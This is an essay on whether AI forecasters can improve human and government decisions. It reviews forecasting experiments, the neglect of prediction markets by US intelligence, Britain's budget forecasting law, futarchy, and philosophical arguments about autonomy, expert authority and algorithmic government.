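In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI assistant makes ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023, they asked people recruited online to forecast six numbers for the end of December, including the dollar-rouble exchange rate, the number of commercial flights operating and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean. They analysed the answers of 991 people.

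Each person could chat with one of three assistants. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest language models at the time, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar things had happened before. The third, for the control group, was an older and weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the flawed one, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors on each question. Compared with the control group, errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the flawed one. The difference between the two assistant groups could be due to chance.

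Oddly, bad advice helped as much as good advice. When the researchers asked both assistants for their own forecasts, the flawed one did worse on all six questions. It overestimated the Mediterranean arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people gained partly from the conversation itself, because discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes them think harder.

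But much of the oddity comes from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many people guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast among the flawed assistant's users was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which happened to bring it closer to the truth. Without this question, errors were 41% smaller than the control group's for the good assistant's users and 29% smaller for the flawed assistant's users, and the difference between the two assistants' users was statistically significant. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so this analysis is weaker evidence than the original one.

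Across all six questions, the median forecast of the flawed assistant's users was more accurate than the control group's. Without the Bitcoin question, however, their median's error was nearly twice the control group's (0.28 against 0.15), although the average user still did better than the average person in the control group. The flawed assistant may have kept individuals from making wild guesses while pushing many of them in the same wrong direction.

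The trial didn't measure how people with an assistant compare with people who have no AI, because even the control group had a chatbot. It also didn't test whether people would seek advice unprompted, since everyone had to consult the assistant at least once and the most accurate forecasters had a chance of winning a $100 prize. Few people have strong feelings about the number of flights in operation, but a voter who hears that her party's main policy will probably fail may be much less willing to listen.

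### When human judgement makes an AI forecast worse

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied a task on which the AI did much better than the people. Language models and people read the same anonymous 500-word summaries of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025, and predicted which would raise the most. The people were 346 managers, who each compared three pairs of projects, and three investors with business-school training, who each ranked all 30.

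The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing would average 0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, which was worse than Gemini alone. Merging Gemini's with another strong model's gave 0.77, but that gain could be due to chance.

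Thirty projects is a small sample, and the gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The managers also did much better when judged by how much their top picks raised, which an investor might care about more. Their top five raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. The managers were poor at ordering the mediocre projects but good at spotting the big winners, as were many of the language models.

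Adding a person's estimate to an AI's can make a forecast worse. Suppose the AI's average squared error is 1 and a manager's is 4, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she splits the difference between the two estimates, the average squared error is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, so she would do better to copy the AI. If she instead moves only a fifth of the way from the AI's estimate towards her own, it is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is better than either could do alone. Her estimate can therefore improve the forecast, but only if she knows how little weight to give it. If her mistakes were similar enough to the AI's, she should give it none.

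Csaszar and colleagues merged finished rankings, so they didn't test what happens when people discuss a question with an AI. They mention another recent experiment in which using a language model changed how broadly people thought about strategic decisions but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

Their result is compatible with the assistant trial's, because someone who consults a better forecaster will usually improve but may still do worse than if she had copied its answer. Schoenegger and colleagues expected human help to become less valuable as AI improved. They compared forecasting to chess, where a person working with a computer could contribute decisively for about ten years, until computers became much stronger than people.

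The argument about collective decisions depends more on people improving, because it leaves the decisions to them. A minister can accept an AI's probabilities unchanged and still decide what to aim for. But she will lose some of the benefit if she adjusts every forecast towards her own hunch to show her independence.

### Forecasts that American intelligence ignored

American intelligence agencies had their own crowd forecasts for a decade and hardly used them. From 2010 they ran a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts traded points instead of money on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports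 ever cited them. The agencies also paid for the contest that identified the superforecasters, whose methods proved more accurate than the market, but none of the officials interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to put such forecasts into finished reports.

The market's forecasts appeared more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, though this is disputed. The reports seldom gave numbers, so researchers had to ask a few analysts what probabilities the reports implied. Those analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The agencies may therefore have missed out on a smaller improvement than the market's supporters believed.

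Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these projects, and sorted the obstacles they described into five kinds.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

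One bureaucratic problem was that no office had the job of getting the forecasts used. The National Intelligence Council took on the market and then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a finished system was outside its research mission. Funding ran out in 2020. Citing the market also did little for an analyst's career and may have hurt it. The market gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's, and numerical forecasts create a record of who was wrong.

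One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or a 40% chance of happening. That difference would decide whether the town should build its $30 million flood barrier, because building is worthwhile above 30%. But the town could work out that threshold from the price of the barrier and the damage a flood would do. An official who has never worked out how likely a coup must be to justify evacuating an embassy has no use for a better estimate of the chance of a coup.

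The choice of questions may also have been a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the incoming administration in 2025, argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and score over ones that mattered to policymakers. IARPA wanted to measure how accurate crowds could be, which takes many questions with clear answers. The memo recommends that officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

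These interviews are limited evidence because the researchers found most of the interviewees through forecasting projects or their own academic contacts, and the interviewees' opinions about why the forecasts went unused could be mistaken. Not every part of the government ignored forecasting, either. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes how a State Department bureau that deals with narcotics and law enforcement used Good Judgment's tournaments.

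### What AI would change for officials

AI forecasters could remove some of these obstacles. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, argues that the probability of a single outcome is more useful to researchers studying accuracy than to people making decisions. Decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it less likely and how the alternatives compare. A team of human forecasters is usually too slow and expensive to answer all these questions, but an AI can keep answering follow-up questions.

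That would help the official with the embassy, who could ask how much warning previous coups had given and what an early evacuation would cost. It would also meet a request made in the interviews. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends giving officials some context along with the number when presenting a crowd's forecasts, and putting the system in a central office such as that of the Director of National Intelligence.

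But AI would do little about the obstacle interviewees raised most often. An analyst who fears a record of his mistakes has as much reason to avoid an AI's forecasts as a crowd's, and someone still has to be responsible for using them. Many interviewees thought the solution was a senior official who demanded to see the forecasts. One said putting a few forecasts in the President's Daily Brief would encourage other offices to use them.

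Samotin and colleagues also asked whether analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of interviewees said yes. Analysts would remain free to disagree with the forecast but could no longer ignore it. Opponents worried that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality or come to resent it.

### Britain's budget forecasts

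Britain has a requirement of this kind for its public finances. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body that the government set up in 2010, publishes forecasts of the economy and government borrowing, normally alongside the budget. It estimates the effects of the chancellor's tax and spending decisions but doesn't recommend policies.

On 23 September 2022, the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without an OBR forecast. The OBR had sent him a draft on his first day in office and offered to update it. The pound soon fell to a record low against the dollar, and the government's borrowing costs rose so quickly that the Bank of England stepped in to buy government bonds. Within a month, the prime minister had dismissed Kwarteng, his successor had reversed most of the tax cuts, and the prime minister had announced her resignation.

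The missing forecast was only one reason for the panic. Investors also disliked the tax cuts, and pension funds that needed cash quickly made things worse by selling bonds. An honest forecast might have frightened investors too, but leaving it out suggested to many of them that the government didn't want to know what its plans would do, or didn't want anyone else to know.

Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. The Treasury must ask the OBR for an assessment before announcing tax or spending measures above a set size, currently 1% of national income. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must produce one anyway. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt. The government may still adopt measures that the OBR expects to go badly, but it can't easily avoid getting the OBR's assessment first.

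Unlike the intelligence market, the OBR has a legal duty to forecast, publishes its forecasts, and covers the measures that Parliament is about to consider. Investors, journalists and the opposition all read the forecasts. The British case supports one American interviewee's claim that nothing gets done unless it is "in law".

Governments can also give too much weight to a forecast. In March 2025, the OBR's forecast before new measures showed the government missing its main borrowing rule by £4.1 billion in 2029–30, instead of meeting it with £9.9 billion to spare. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cut planned spending, including on welfare, and restored the £9.9 billion margin. Forecasts of borrowing that far ahead often miss by tens of billions of pounds, so she changed policy in response to a revision much smaller than the likely error. She did so to meet a rule the government had chosen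 itself.

### Making the forecast binding

Under Robin Hanson's futarchy, the most complete plan for separating a society's aims from its forecasts, a government could not ignore the forecasts. Hanson sums it up as voting on values and betting on beliefs.

Suppose a country measures national welfare with a score from 0 to 100, and somebody proposes a law. If betting markets imply a score of 62 in ten years with the law and 60 without it, the law passes. Voters who dislike the results can elect people who will change how the score is calculated.

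The gap between the two prices may not measure what the law would cause, for the same reason that the stimulus looked harmful. Traders could also manipulate the prices. Suppose the law would produce a score of 58, and a company that would profit from it buys contracts until the price reaches 62. Hanson answers that other traders can then sell to the company and expect to gain four points on every contract, so the attempt attracts people who will correct the price. This works if they know the true value and have enough money. But a company that stood to gain a billion pounds from the law could afford to lose a lot in a market with few other traders.

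The welfare score is a harder problem, because voters have to define it in advance. If it leaves out the birdwatcher's marsh, the markets will give the marsh no weight. Officials could also raise the score without improving anyone's life, for example by changing how hospitals record illness.

No country has tried futarchy, but some cryptocurrency organisations have. MetaDAO has used markets to decide on proposals since 2023, mostly by asking whether a proposal would raise the price of its own token. In 2025, Optimism let forecasters with play money choose which projects would receive grants, and they greatly overestimated how much money the projects would attract. Futarchy is unusually easy for these groups because their members mostly want the same thing and can measure it every day.

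Futarchy would also be hard to introduce, because officials who wouldn't mention a market's forecasts in their reports are unlikely to let a market make their decisions. Requiring them to publish the forecast and respond to it, as Britain does, is a much smaller change and leaves the final decision with people.

### Finding out what a group wants

People can't vote on values very well if they haven't worked out what they agree on. Google DeepMind has tested an AI system that helps people find that agreement, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, and the results appeared in 2024.

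In a typical session, about five people each write down their views on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the best overall support. The members then criticise that statement, and the system uses their comments to write a new version.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, but good mediators are scarce and a machine can work with thousands of small groups at once.

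The Habermas Machine doesn't forecast anything. If all five people in a group wrongly believe that a flood barrier would cost $3 million, the machine may help them agree on a statement in favour of building one. It would be more useful if the group saw forecasts first and officials had some reason to read what the group wrote. The experiment tested whether people could agree, so it doesn't show whether a government would listen to them.

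### Forecasts that people don't want to believe

People may also reject a forecast because they dislike it. Scott Alexander may have done this when he set aside forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for an AI treaty, saying the question was too unusual. One way to test that reason is to ask whether he would have given it if the forecasts had been 40%. A better safeguard is to decide which questions to trust a forecaster with before seeing its answers.

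He may not have needed to reject these forecasts. Suppose a treaty would be worth $100 billion, and a campaign could raise the chance of getting it from 1% to 2% (invented numbers). The campaign would be worth up to $1 billion, even though it would almost certainly fail. People who think that accepting a low probability means giving up have a strong motive to dispute the forecast.

Alexander doubts that AI forecasters will improve policy much, at least at first. In Astral Codex Ten, he points out that governments already follow some policies that no honest, well-informed expert supports. If experts can't stop these policies, it isn't clear why an AI would. He also sees clever people on social media repeat claims that they could disprove by briefly consulting an AI, including some people who are building or investing in that AI.

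Alexander does see some grounds for hope. People who find an 11% forecast from a human absurdly precise may accept it from a machine, because science fiction has taught them that machines talk like that. A well-known AI forecaster could earn a reputation like that of the election forecaster Nate Silver, and unlike Silver it could answer everyone's questions. His main hope is that AIs could gradually build public trust in their judgement by making some very good calls, just as he thinks experts lost that trust by making some very bad ones in the late 2010s and early 2020s.

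Shulman is more optimistic because he thinks leaders would use trusted AI advisors to get results they already want. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests that an AI could also persuade voters if it came from their own political side. A conservative who distrusts vaccines might dismiss a public health agency but listen to Grok, the AI from Elon Musk's company, if it told him that anti-vaccine claims were killing conservatives in particular.

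Shulman also takes seriously the possibility that AI will make public understanding worse. Many people choose news that flatters their side, and they might choose an AI that did the same if it gave them an excuse to think it was honest. Hardly anybody would pay for a service that openly promised to lie to them. AI would also make it cheap to produce persuasive material for beliefs that few experts would defend. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better.

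The record of American intelligence is evidence against the idea that leaders will use good forecasts because they want results. Many potential readers of its forecasts had a great deal at stake, and more than half the interviewees described a lack of interest. But those forecasts mostly answered questions that no leader had asked. A president would probably find it harder to ignore Shulman's imagined adviser, which talks about the president's own re-election. The interviewees also believed that one senior supporter could have made the difference, which fits Shulman's view.

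Alexander's hope that trust will follow a good record is plausible but will probably take years to test. Nearly half the interviewees thought people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were, so publishing the record should help. One interviewee thought a few stories about forecasts that had changed an important decision would do more than any rigorous study. That may be true, but even a poor forecaster can collect a few such stories by luck. And if forecasts had a good record on elections and oil prices, people could still say, as Alexander did, that the question they care about is different.

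Even if everyone trusted the forecasts completely, governments would keep some policies that experts oppose. A government that keeps an expensive tariff to please steelworkers in a marginal district may know exactly what the tariff costs. A better forecast of that cost would make no difference unless the voters who pay for the tariff saw the forecast and cared enough to switch parties.

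## Is a choice still free when its consequences have been forecast?

If people act on AI forecasts, the forecasts will shape their choices, and some critics think this will make the choices less free. The simplest reply is that a forecast gives people information without removing any of their options. A patient who learns that knee surgery has a 4% chance of a serious complication can still have the surgery or refuse it, and she now has a better idea of which option will get her what she wants.

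In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks the official may grab him and turn him back. This hardly infringes his liberty, because liberty means doing what you desire, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is merely risky, the official should warn him and let him decide, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think.

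AI forecasts nearly always describe risks rather than certainties, so on Mill's view they justify warnings and hardly ever justify force. If the bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing, a man who is late for dinner may turn back, while a doctor on her way to a dying patient may cross. Mill similarly argues that the state may make shops label poisons, because any buyer would want to know that a bottle contains poison. But he objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would always raise the price and would prevent some people with a legitimate use for poison from getting any. Telling a couple that they have an 85% chance of divorce is like labelling the bottle, while forbidding them to marry without a favourable forecast would be like requiring the certificate, but worse.

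In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that a free life requires more than the absence of force. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit. Wall explains in *Autonomy and Options* that even if nobody pushed the man, he can't live on his own terms because he has no meaningful choices left.

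Forecasts can help with the first two conditions because they give people better information to reason with and can show which options are real. Wall describes someone who believes she has several options when she has only one. Wall thinks her choice lacks something even if she would have made it anyway. A school-leaver choosing between three courses might be in nearly that position if two of them will probably close before she graduates. With a forecast, she could learn this in time to look for others.

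Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation. An honest forecast that somebody asked for doesn't threaten it, but the people who decide what to forecast, or who use the forecast, might.

### Which outcomes get a forecast

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of an AI that reads a couple's texts and emails and tells them they have an 85% chance of divorcing within five years if they marry. He presents this as the least offensive and most useful way for an AI to have opinions about somebody's life.

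Even if the forecast of an 85% chance of divorce is accurate, it gives a lopsided comparison, because people who don't marry can't divorce. Judged only by the chance of divorce, marriage looks worse than staying single for any couple, however happy. A fair comparison needs outcomes that could happen whether or not they marry. Suppose the woman has a 45% chance of being content in ten years if she marries her partner and 40% if she doesn't (invented numbers). She might then sensibly marry him despite the 85% chance of divorce.

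An AI is more likely to report a couple's chance of divorce than how content they will be, because courts record divorces, and developers can train a system on those records and check its forecasts against them. Contentment is harder to measure, and people disagree about what it is. Alexander's voter has the same problem. Governments publish figures on recessions, so an AI can give her a fairly precise forecast of one, but only a much vaguer forecast of whether four years of a president will make people lonelier or less honest. The vaguer forecast is easier to ignore, even if she cares more about loneliness and honesty and nobody is trying to mislead her.

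Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who published a book on prediction in 2026, makes a broader complaint. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That’s bad news* (Véliz, 2026), she argues that predictions sound like descriptions but are closer to commands. That is plausible when a technology executive predicts that every business will soon use his product. It is less plausible for the 7% forecast about colds, which left a donor free to decide that a small chance of ending them was worth paying for. But a forecaster who mentions only divorce still gives the couple a strong hint about what to do.

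Human advisers give hints too. A mother who dislikes the fiancé is more likely to mention divorce than one who wants grandchildren. If the AI said nothing, the couple would rely on whichever outcomes their families happened to raise. They could also write down their hopes and fears before seeing any numbers, then ask the AI about each one, including those it can answer only roughly.

This is a good reply for people who know what matters to them. Others will decide what matters from the list they are shown, so an AI advisor should at least tell them which important outcomes it can't forecast well.

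### The price of disagreeing

In the earlier vaccine example, the minister followed a public forecast because she feared blame. That fear also narrows her discretion. She can legally refuse the vaccine, but a minister with a tiny majority may lose office over that much blame.

Mill opposed taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get. He argued that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to people who can't afford the new price, and a penalty on everyone else who buys it.

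However, Mill defended choices that concern only the person who makes them, and a minister's choices affect millions of other people. They are entitled to ask why she rejected a forecast, but the pressure does harm if they blame her whatever her reasons. She could protect herself by publishing her own probability and her reasons at the time. Many such disagreements would show whether she or the AI was usually more accurate.

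Private citizens owe nobody such an explanation, but they may find it hard to keep a forecast secret. Alexander expects that investors "will definitely be asking" what AI forecasters predict for a company's new projects. Suppose nine founders have forecasts of success ranging from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, and nobody has to reveal them. Investors who see no forecasts will assume the average, 50%, so the founder with 90% shows hers. The average of the remaining eight is 45%, so the founder with 80% gains by showing his. The same reasoning applies to each founder in turn until only the one with 10% stays silent, and investors can infer that forecast from the silence.

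Each founder showed the forecast voluntarily, but together they made it impossible for any founder to withhold it. Mill would probably not object to the investors, since he allows people to avoid anyone they think it unwise to deal with. But a couple might reasonably not want a landlord to ask for their divorce forecast before offering a joint lease. A ban on asking would protect them better than a right to keep the forecast secret, because the landlord could draw conclusions from a refusal. American law already stops health insurers from demanding genetic tests.

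### When other people use the forecast

Landlords and insurers don't need the couple's forecast if they can make their own. Véliz points out that predictive algorithms already help decide who gets insurance, a loan or a flat, and inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. These forecasts can close off options for people who may never learn that a forecast was made about them.

In *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation about Véliz's book, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss what can happen when an algorithm decides that a job applicant would be a bad employee. Most other companies use similar algorithms trained on similar data, so they turn her down too. She stays unemployed, and the first company can claim that its algorithm was right. Véliz adds that people with unusual careers are especially at risk, because the algorithm looks for candidates who resemble past successes. Most of Amazon's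 past successful candidates were men, and a hiring algorithm the company tried out marked down CVs that mentioned, for instance, a women's football team.

Véliz compares such predictions to perfect crimes because their mistakes can go undetected. A weather forecaster who wrongly predicts rain finds out the next day, but an employer who wrongly rejects an applicant never sees how well she would have done the job. Employers could find some of these mistakes by hiring a few rejected applicants at random, much as a government could test a policy by using a lottery to decide who it applies to, but few employers would want to.

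However, lenders and employers can't accept everyone, and without a forecast they use cruder criteria. Suppose a bank lends only to people with less than a 15% chance of defaulting. In one district the average chance is 20%, so the bank turns down all 100 applicants. An AI then estimates that 80 of them have a 10% chance and 20 have a 60% chance. The 80 can now get loans. The other 20 are still turned down, so they are no worse off, although about eight of them would have repaid.

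The same AI that gave applicants more options in the first district takes options away from some in another. The average chance of default there is 12%, and all 100 applicants used to get loans. The AI forecasts an 8% chance for 90 of them and a 48% chance for the other ten. Those ten are now refused loans, although about five of them would have repaid. All these numbers are invented.

Véliz would allow forecasts about populations, which public health needs, but not forecasts that decide whether an individual gets a job or a grant, and least of all forecasts about defendants. She thinks forecasts about individuals treat a person as an object with a fixed future instead of someone who can beat the odds. A complete ban would be hard to apply, because a bank that checks whether an applicant repaid her last loan is already making a forecast. But Véliz also asks whether open criteria that people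 can contest would be better than machine pattern-matching. A rule such as "two years of repayments on time" may be less accurate than an AI, but it gives the applicant something she can do to qualify.

Véliz exaggerates when she says there are no rules for such predictions. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and European Union law lets people contest many important decisions that a computer makes alone. But she is right that these protections leave many uses of prediction uncovered.

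Forecasts need the most caution in court. Mill warned that governments are much more likely to abuse their power to prevent crimes than their power to punish them, because almost anything a free person does could be said to make some crime easier. Yet he accepted one kind of individual forecast. He thought the law could punish a man for getting drunk if he had already been convicted of violence while drunk, but should leave other drinkers alone. That restriction rests on the man's own conduct, whereas a longer sentence because people of his age and postcode often reoffend would rest largely on what others did, and he could do nothing about that.

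### Being told what you will choose

The 85% chance of divorce is partly a forecast of the couple's own decisions, since one of them would have to end the marriage. Some people find this kind of forecast the most disturbing, because if a machine can predict what you will choose, it may seem that you aren't really choosing.

Véliz comes close to this view in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*. She argues that freedom needs an unpredictable future, and that predictions about people become more accurate because somebody is controlling what they do. For example, locking a man up makes it easy to predict where he will be tomorrow.

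People can be predictable without being controlled, although control also makes them predictable. A pollster who interviews 10,000 voters instead of 500 will usually make a better forecast, and the voters are just as free. If a friend writes down what you will order for dinner and seals it in an envelope, you deliberate exactly as you would have otherwise, and you may be easy to predict because you know what you like.

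If you open the envelope before you order, though, the prediction can affect your choice. You might defy it. In 1971 Muhammad Ali predicted that his fight with Joe Frazier would be no contest. Frazier won, and according to Véliz, the prediction made him fight harder than ever. She recommends treating predictions as invitations to defy them. A diner who always chooses the option the AI rates less likely will prove it wrong every time, so telling her the forecast gives her more control over whether it comes true.

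The other possible effect is that people give up. Suppose the school-leaver is still deciding between nursing and art when an AI tells her that she has a 90% chance of choosing nursing. She may take this as a sign that the matter is settled and stop thinking, even though the forecast gives her no reason to become a nurse. She would still have her freedom of choice, since both schools would accept her, but she would lose some autonomy. Defiance has the same weakness, because someone who picks art just to prove the AI wrong hasn't weighed art on its merits either.

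When someone is making a choice, the best way to protect her freedom is to leave out forecasts of what she will choose, unless she asks for them. She can decide well from forecasts of what each option would lead to.

Forecasts of her later choices can be more useful. Wall discusses options that entice people away from their own plans, like the song of the Sirens in the story of Ulysses, and argues that having such an option can reduce a person's autonomy. A gambler might ask how likely he is to leave a casino within an hour of going in. If the answer is 5%, he can ask the casino to ban him. The forecast helps him live as he wants to, even though he uses it to remove an option. (If the casino had the same forecast, it might send him a voucher.)

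The couple could use their forecast in a similar way. An 85% chance of divorce sounds final on its own. If the AI added that settling their arguments about money before the wedding would lower the chance to 50%, they would have something they could do about it.

### Why knowing best doesn't make someone the boss

So far, the person who hears the forecast has also made the decision. Suppose that for twenty years an AI has forecast the effects of policies better than any parliament. Someone might then propose that the AI should make the decisions itself.

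The philosopher David Estlund calls this kind of reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others what should be done. But he argues that knowing better doesn't give them authority, which he defines as the moral power to require others to obey. As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a brilliant surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never agreed to obey their government, so its authority needs some other justification.

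Estlund thinks this justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some that are mistaken. He excludes views such as the belief that one race should rule the others. In his example, if knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, whoever had the true religion could rule everyone who reasonably doubted it. He made a similar argument at Cato Unbound (2006) against giving economists or university graduates extra political power. Some reasonable citizens might doubt that these groups would decide better, and that doubt is enough to undermine the justification even if it is mistaken.

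A forecaster with a long public record is harder to doubt than a priest. If an AI had beaten everyone at predicting unemployment for twenty years, a citizen would need a good reason to dismiss its next prediction. But the record covers only predictions that people can check against what happened. Citizens could still reasonably question the AI's claims about what a policy would cause, and they would have even more reason to question its advice on how much unemployment to accept to save a marsh.

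Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. If fairness were all that mattered, we could replace elections with coin tosses, which give everyone an equal chance of influencing the result because no one can influence it. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials better than chance at finding the truth. On this account, AI forecasts should have the same role in a democracy as expert witnesses have in court. Expert witnesses can help the jury reach a better verdict, and both sides can question them, but they don't vote on the verdict.

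Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan's answer to Estlund. Brennan agrees that expertise gives nobody a right to rule. A nutritionist can't force you to follow a diet, however good it would be for you. But he argues that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others either. If a town's voters ignore an excellent flood forecast and refuse to build a barrier, a family by the river may drown because of a decision it opposed.

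That is a serious objection to careless voting, but it doesn't show that the forecaster should decide instead. Someone would have to judge which voters were incompetent, and reasonable people would dispute that judgment too. We could deal with much of the problem without taking away anyone's vote if we gave everyone the forecast before the vote and protected the family's basic rights whatever the result.

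### Reasons that citizens can't follow

Citizens can also lose control without anyone taking it from them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. In his example of tax enforcement, an algorithm might pick people to audit only when an official asks. It might instead search constantly and issue recommendations, or even court summonses, which officials can override. Or it might run without any human supervision.

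An official who can override the system isn't necessarily in control. Some algorithms use combinations of factors too complex for anyone to understand, and an official who doesn't know why the system picked a taxpayer has no basis for disagreeing. Danaher calls this problem opacity and distinguishes it from the more familiar worry that governments collect data secretly. Even a government that published all its data might be unable to explain its decisions.

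Danaher thinks a legitimate procedure needs both good results and some respect for the people it governs, including a chance to understand it and take part. Opaque algorithms may improve the results while making the procedure harder to understand. He considers resisting such systems and accommodating them, and doubts that either will work without risking other things people value.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity isn't wrong in itself. It makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the government's obligations, and it isn't clear that an algorithm has such obligations. This is a puzzle for anyone who objects to rule by algorithms, but it matters much less if the AI only forecasts, because the minister who acts on the forecast clearly has obligations, including one to explain her decision. She explains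 it poorly if she can say that the system gave an outcome a 70% chance but not why.

AI forecasters that write out their reasons may not solve this problem, because a language model's written explanation may not describe what produced its number. Citizens can still check the explanation as they would any other argument. The long failure of cold vaccines, for example, is a good reason for a low forecast however the AI arrived at it. A number that nobody can support with independent reasons may still be useful for deciding how many ambulances to have ready, but it is a much weaker basis for sending somebody a court summons.

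### Forecasts of options and forecasts of choosers

Whether a choice is still free therefore depends mostly on who asks for the forecast, what it describes and who acts on it. The table compares some typical uses, assuming the forecasts are honest.

| Use | Do options stay open? | Do people choose for their own reasons? | Does the group still decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple asks about outcomes they care about and keeps the answers private | Yes | Yes | Not affected |
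| A town sees forecasts, with reasons, before it votes on a flood barrier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI advisor tells voters which candidate to pick and gives no reasons | Yes | Often not | In form only |
| A government carries out whichever policy an AI ranks highest | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | No |
| An insurer uses forecasts of its customers to set their premiums | Not for people who have to pay more | Yes, among what is left | Only if voters chose to allow it |

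The town's vote protects all three kinds of freedom. Residents can vote either way without penalty, they can weigh the reasons, and their votes decide the result. The couple's private forecast protects the two kinds at stake for them. An unexplained recommendation protects only open options. The voter can pick anyone, but if she follows the advice, she can't explain her choice.

The most important distinction is between forecasts people request about their own options and forecasts about them that others use. A woman who asks whether physiotherapy would let her run again gets help with her own decision. If her employer forecasts her sick leave and therefore promotes somebody else, the forecast helps with his decision and removes one of her options. His forecast could be more accurate than the physiotherapy forecast and still leave her less free. Those who use forecasts about other people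 should therefore have to justify them, tell the people concerned and let them object.

Information that helps people predict their own future can also help others predict it. Alexander's couple had to let an AI read their texts and emails to get a good forecast of their marriage. Those messages would also interest a lender who wanted to know whether the couple would soon be paying for two homes. Véliz calls surveillance and prediction "partners in crime" in a passage from her book that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, because people who want to predict others have a reason to watch them. The couple can safely ask for a forecast only if neither their messages nor the answer will reach the lender.

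## Do people who rely on AI advice lose their own judgement?

People who rely on AI advice may follow bad advice, lose the skill to judge without it, or lose the power to refuse it. A driver who trusts a navigation app, for example, might follow it onto a flooded road. After ten years, she may be unable to find her way without it. If her employer docks her pay whenever she leaves the route, she can't refuse the app's directions even when she can see that they are wrong. Researchers have measured how often people follow AI advice and, to some extent, what happens to their skills. Most of the work on losing the power to refuse is still theoretical.

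### How readily people follow AI advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a representative British sample of 2,302 people each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot.

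People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their trust to the stakes. But trusting the advice was probably reasonable here, since only 0.09% of the AI's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone read them. This also means we can't tell from the trial whether people would have rejected bad advice.

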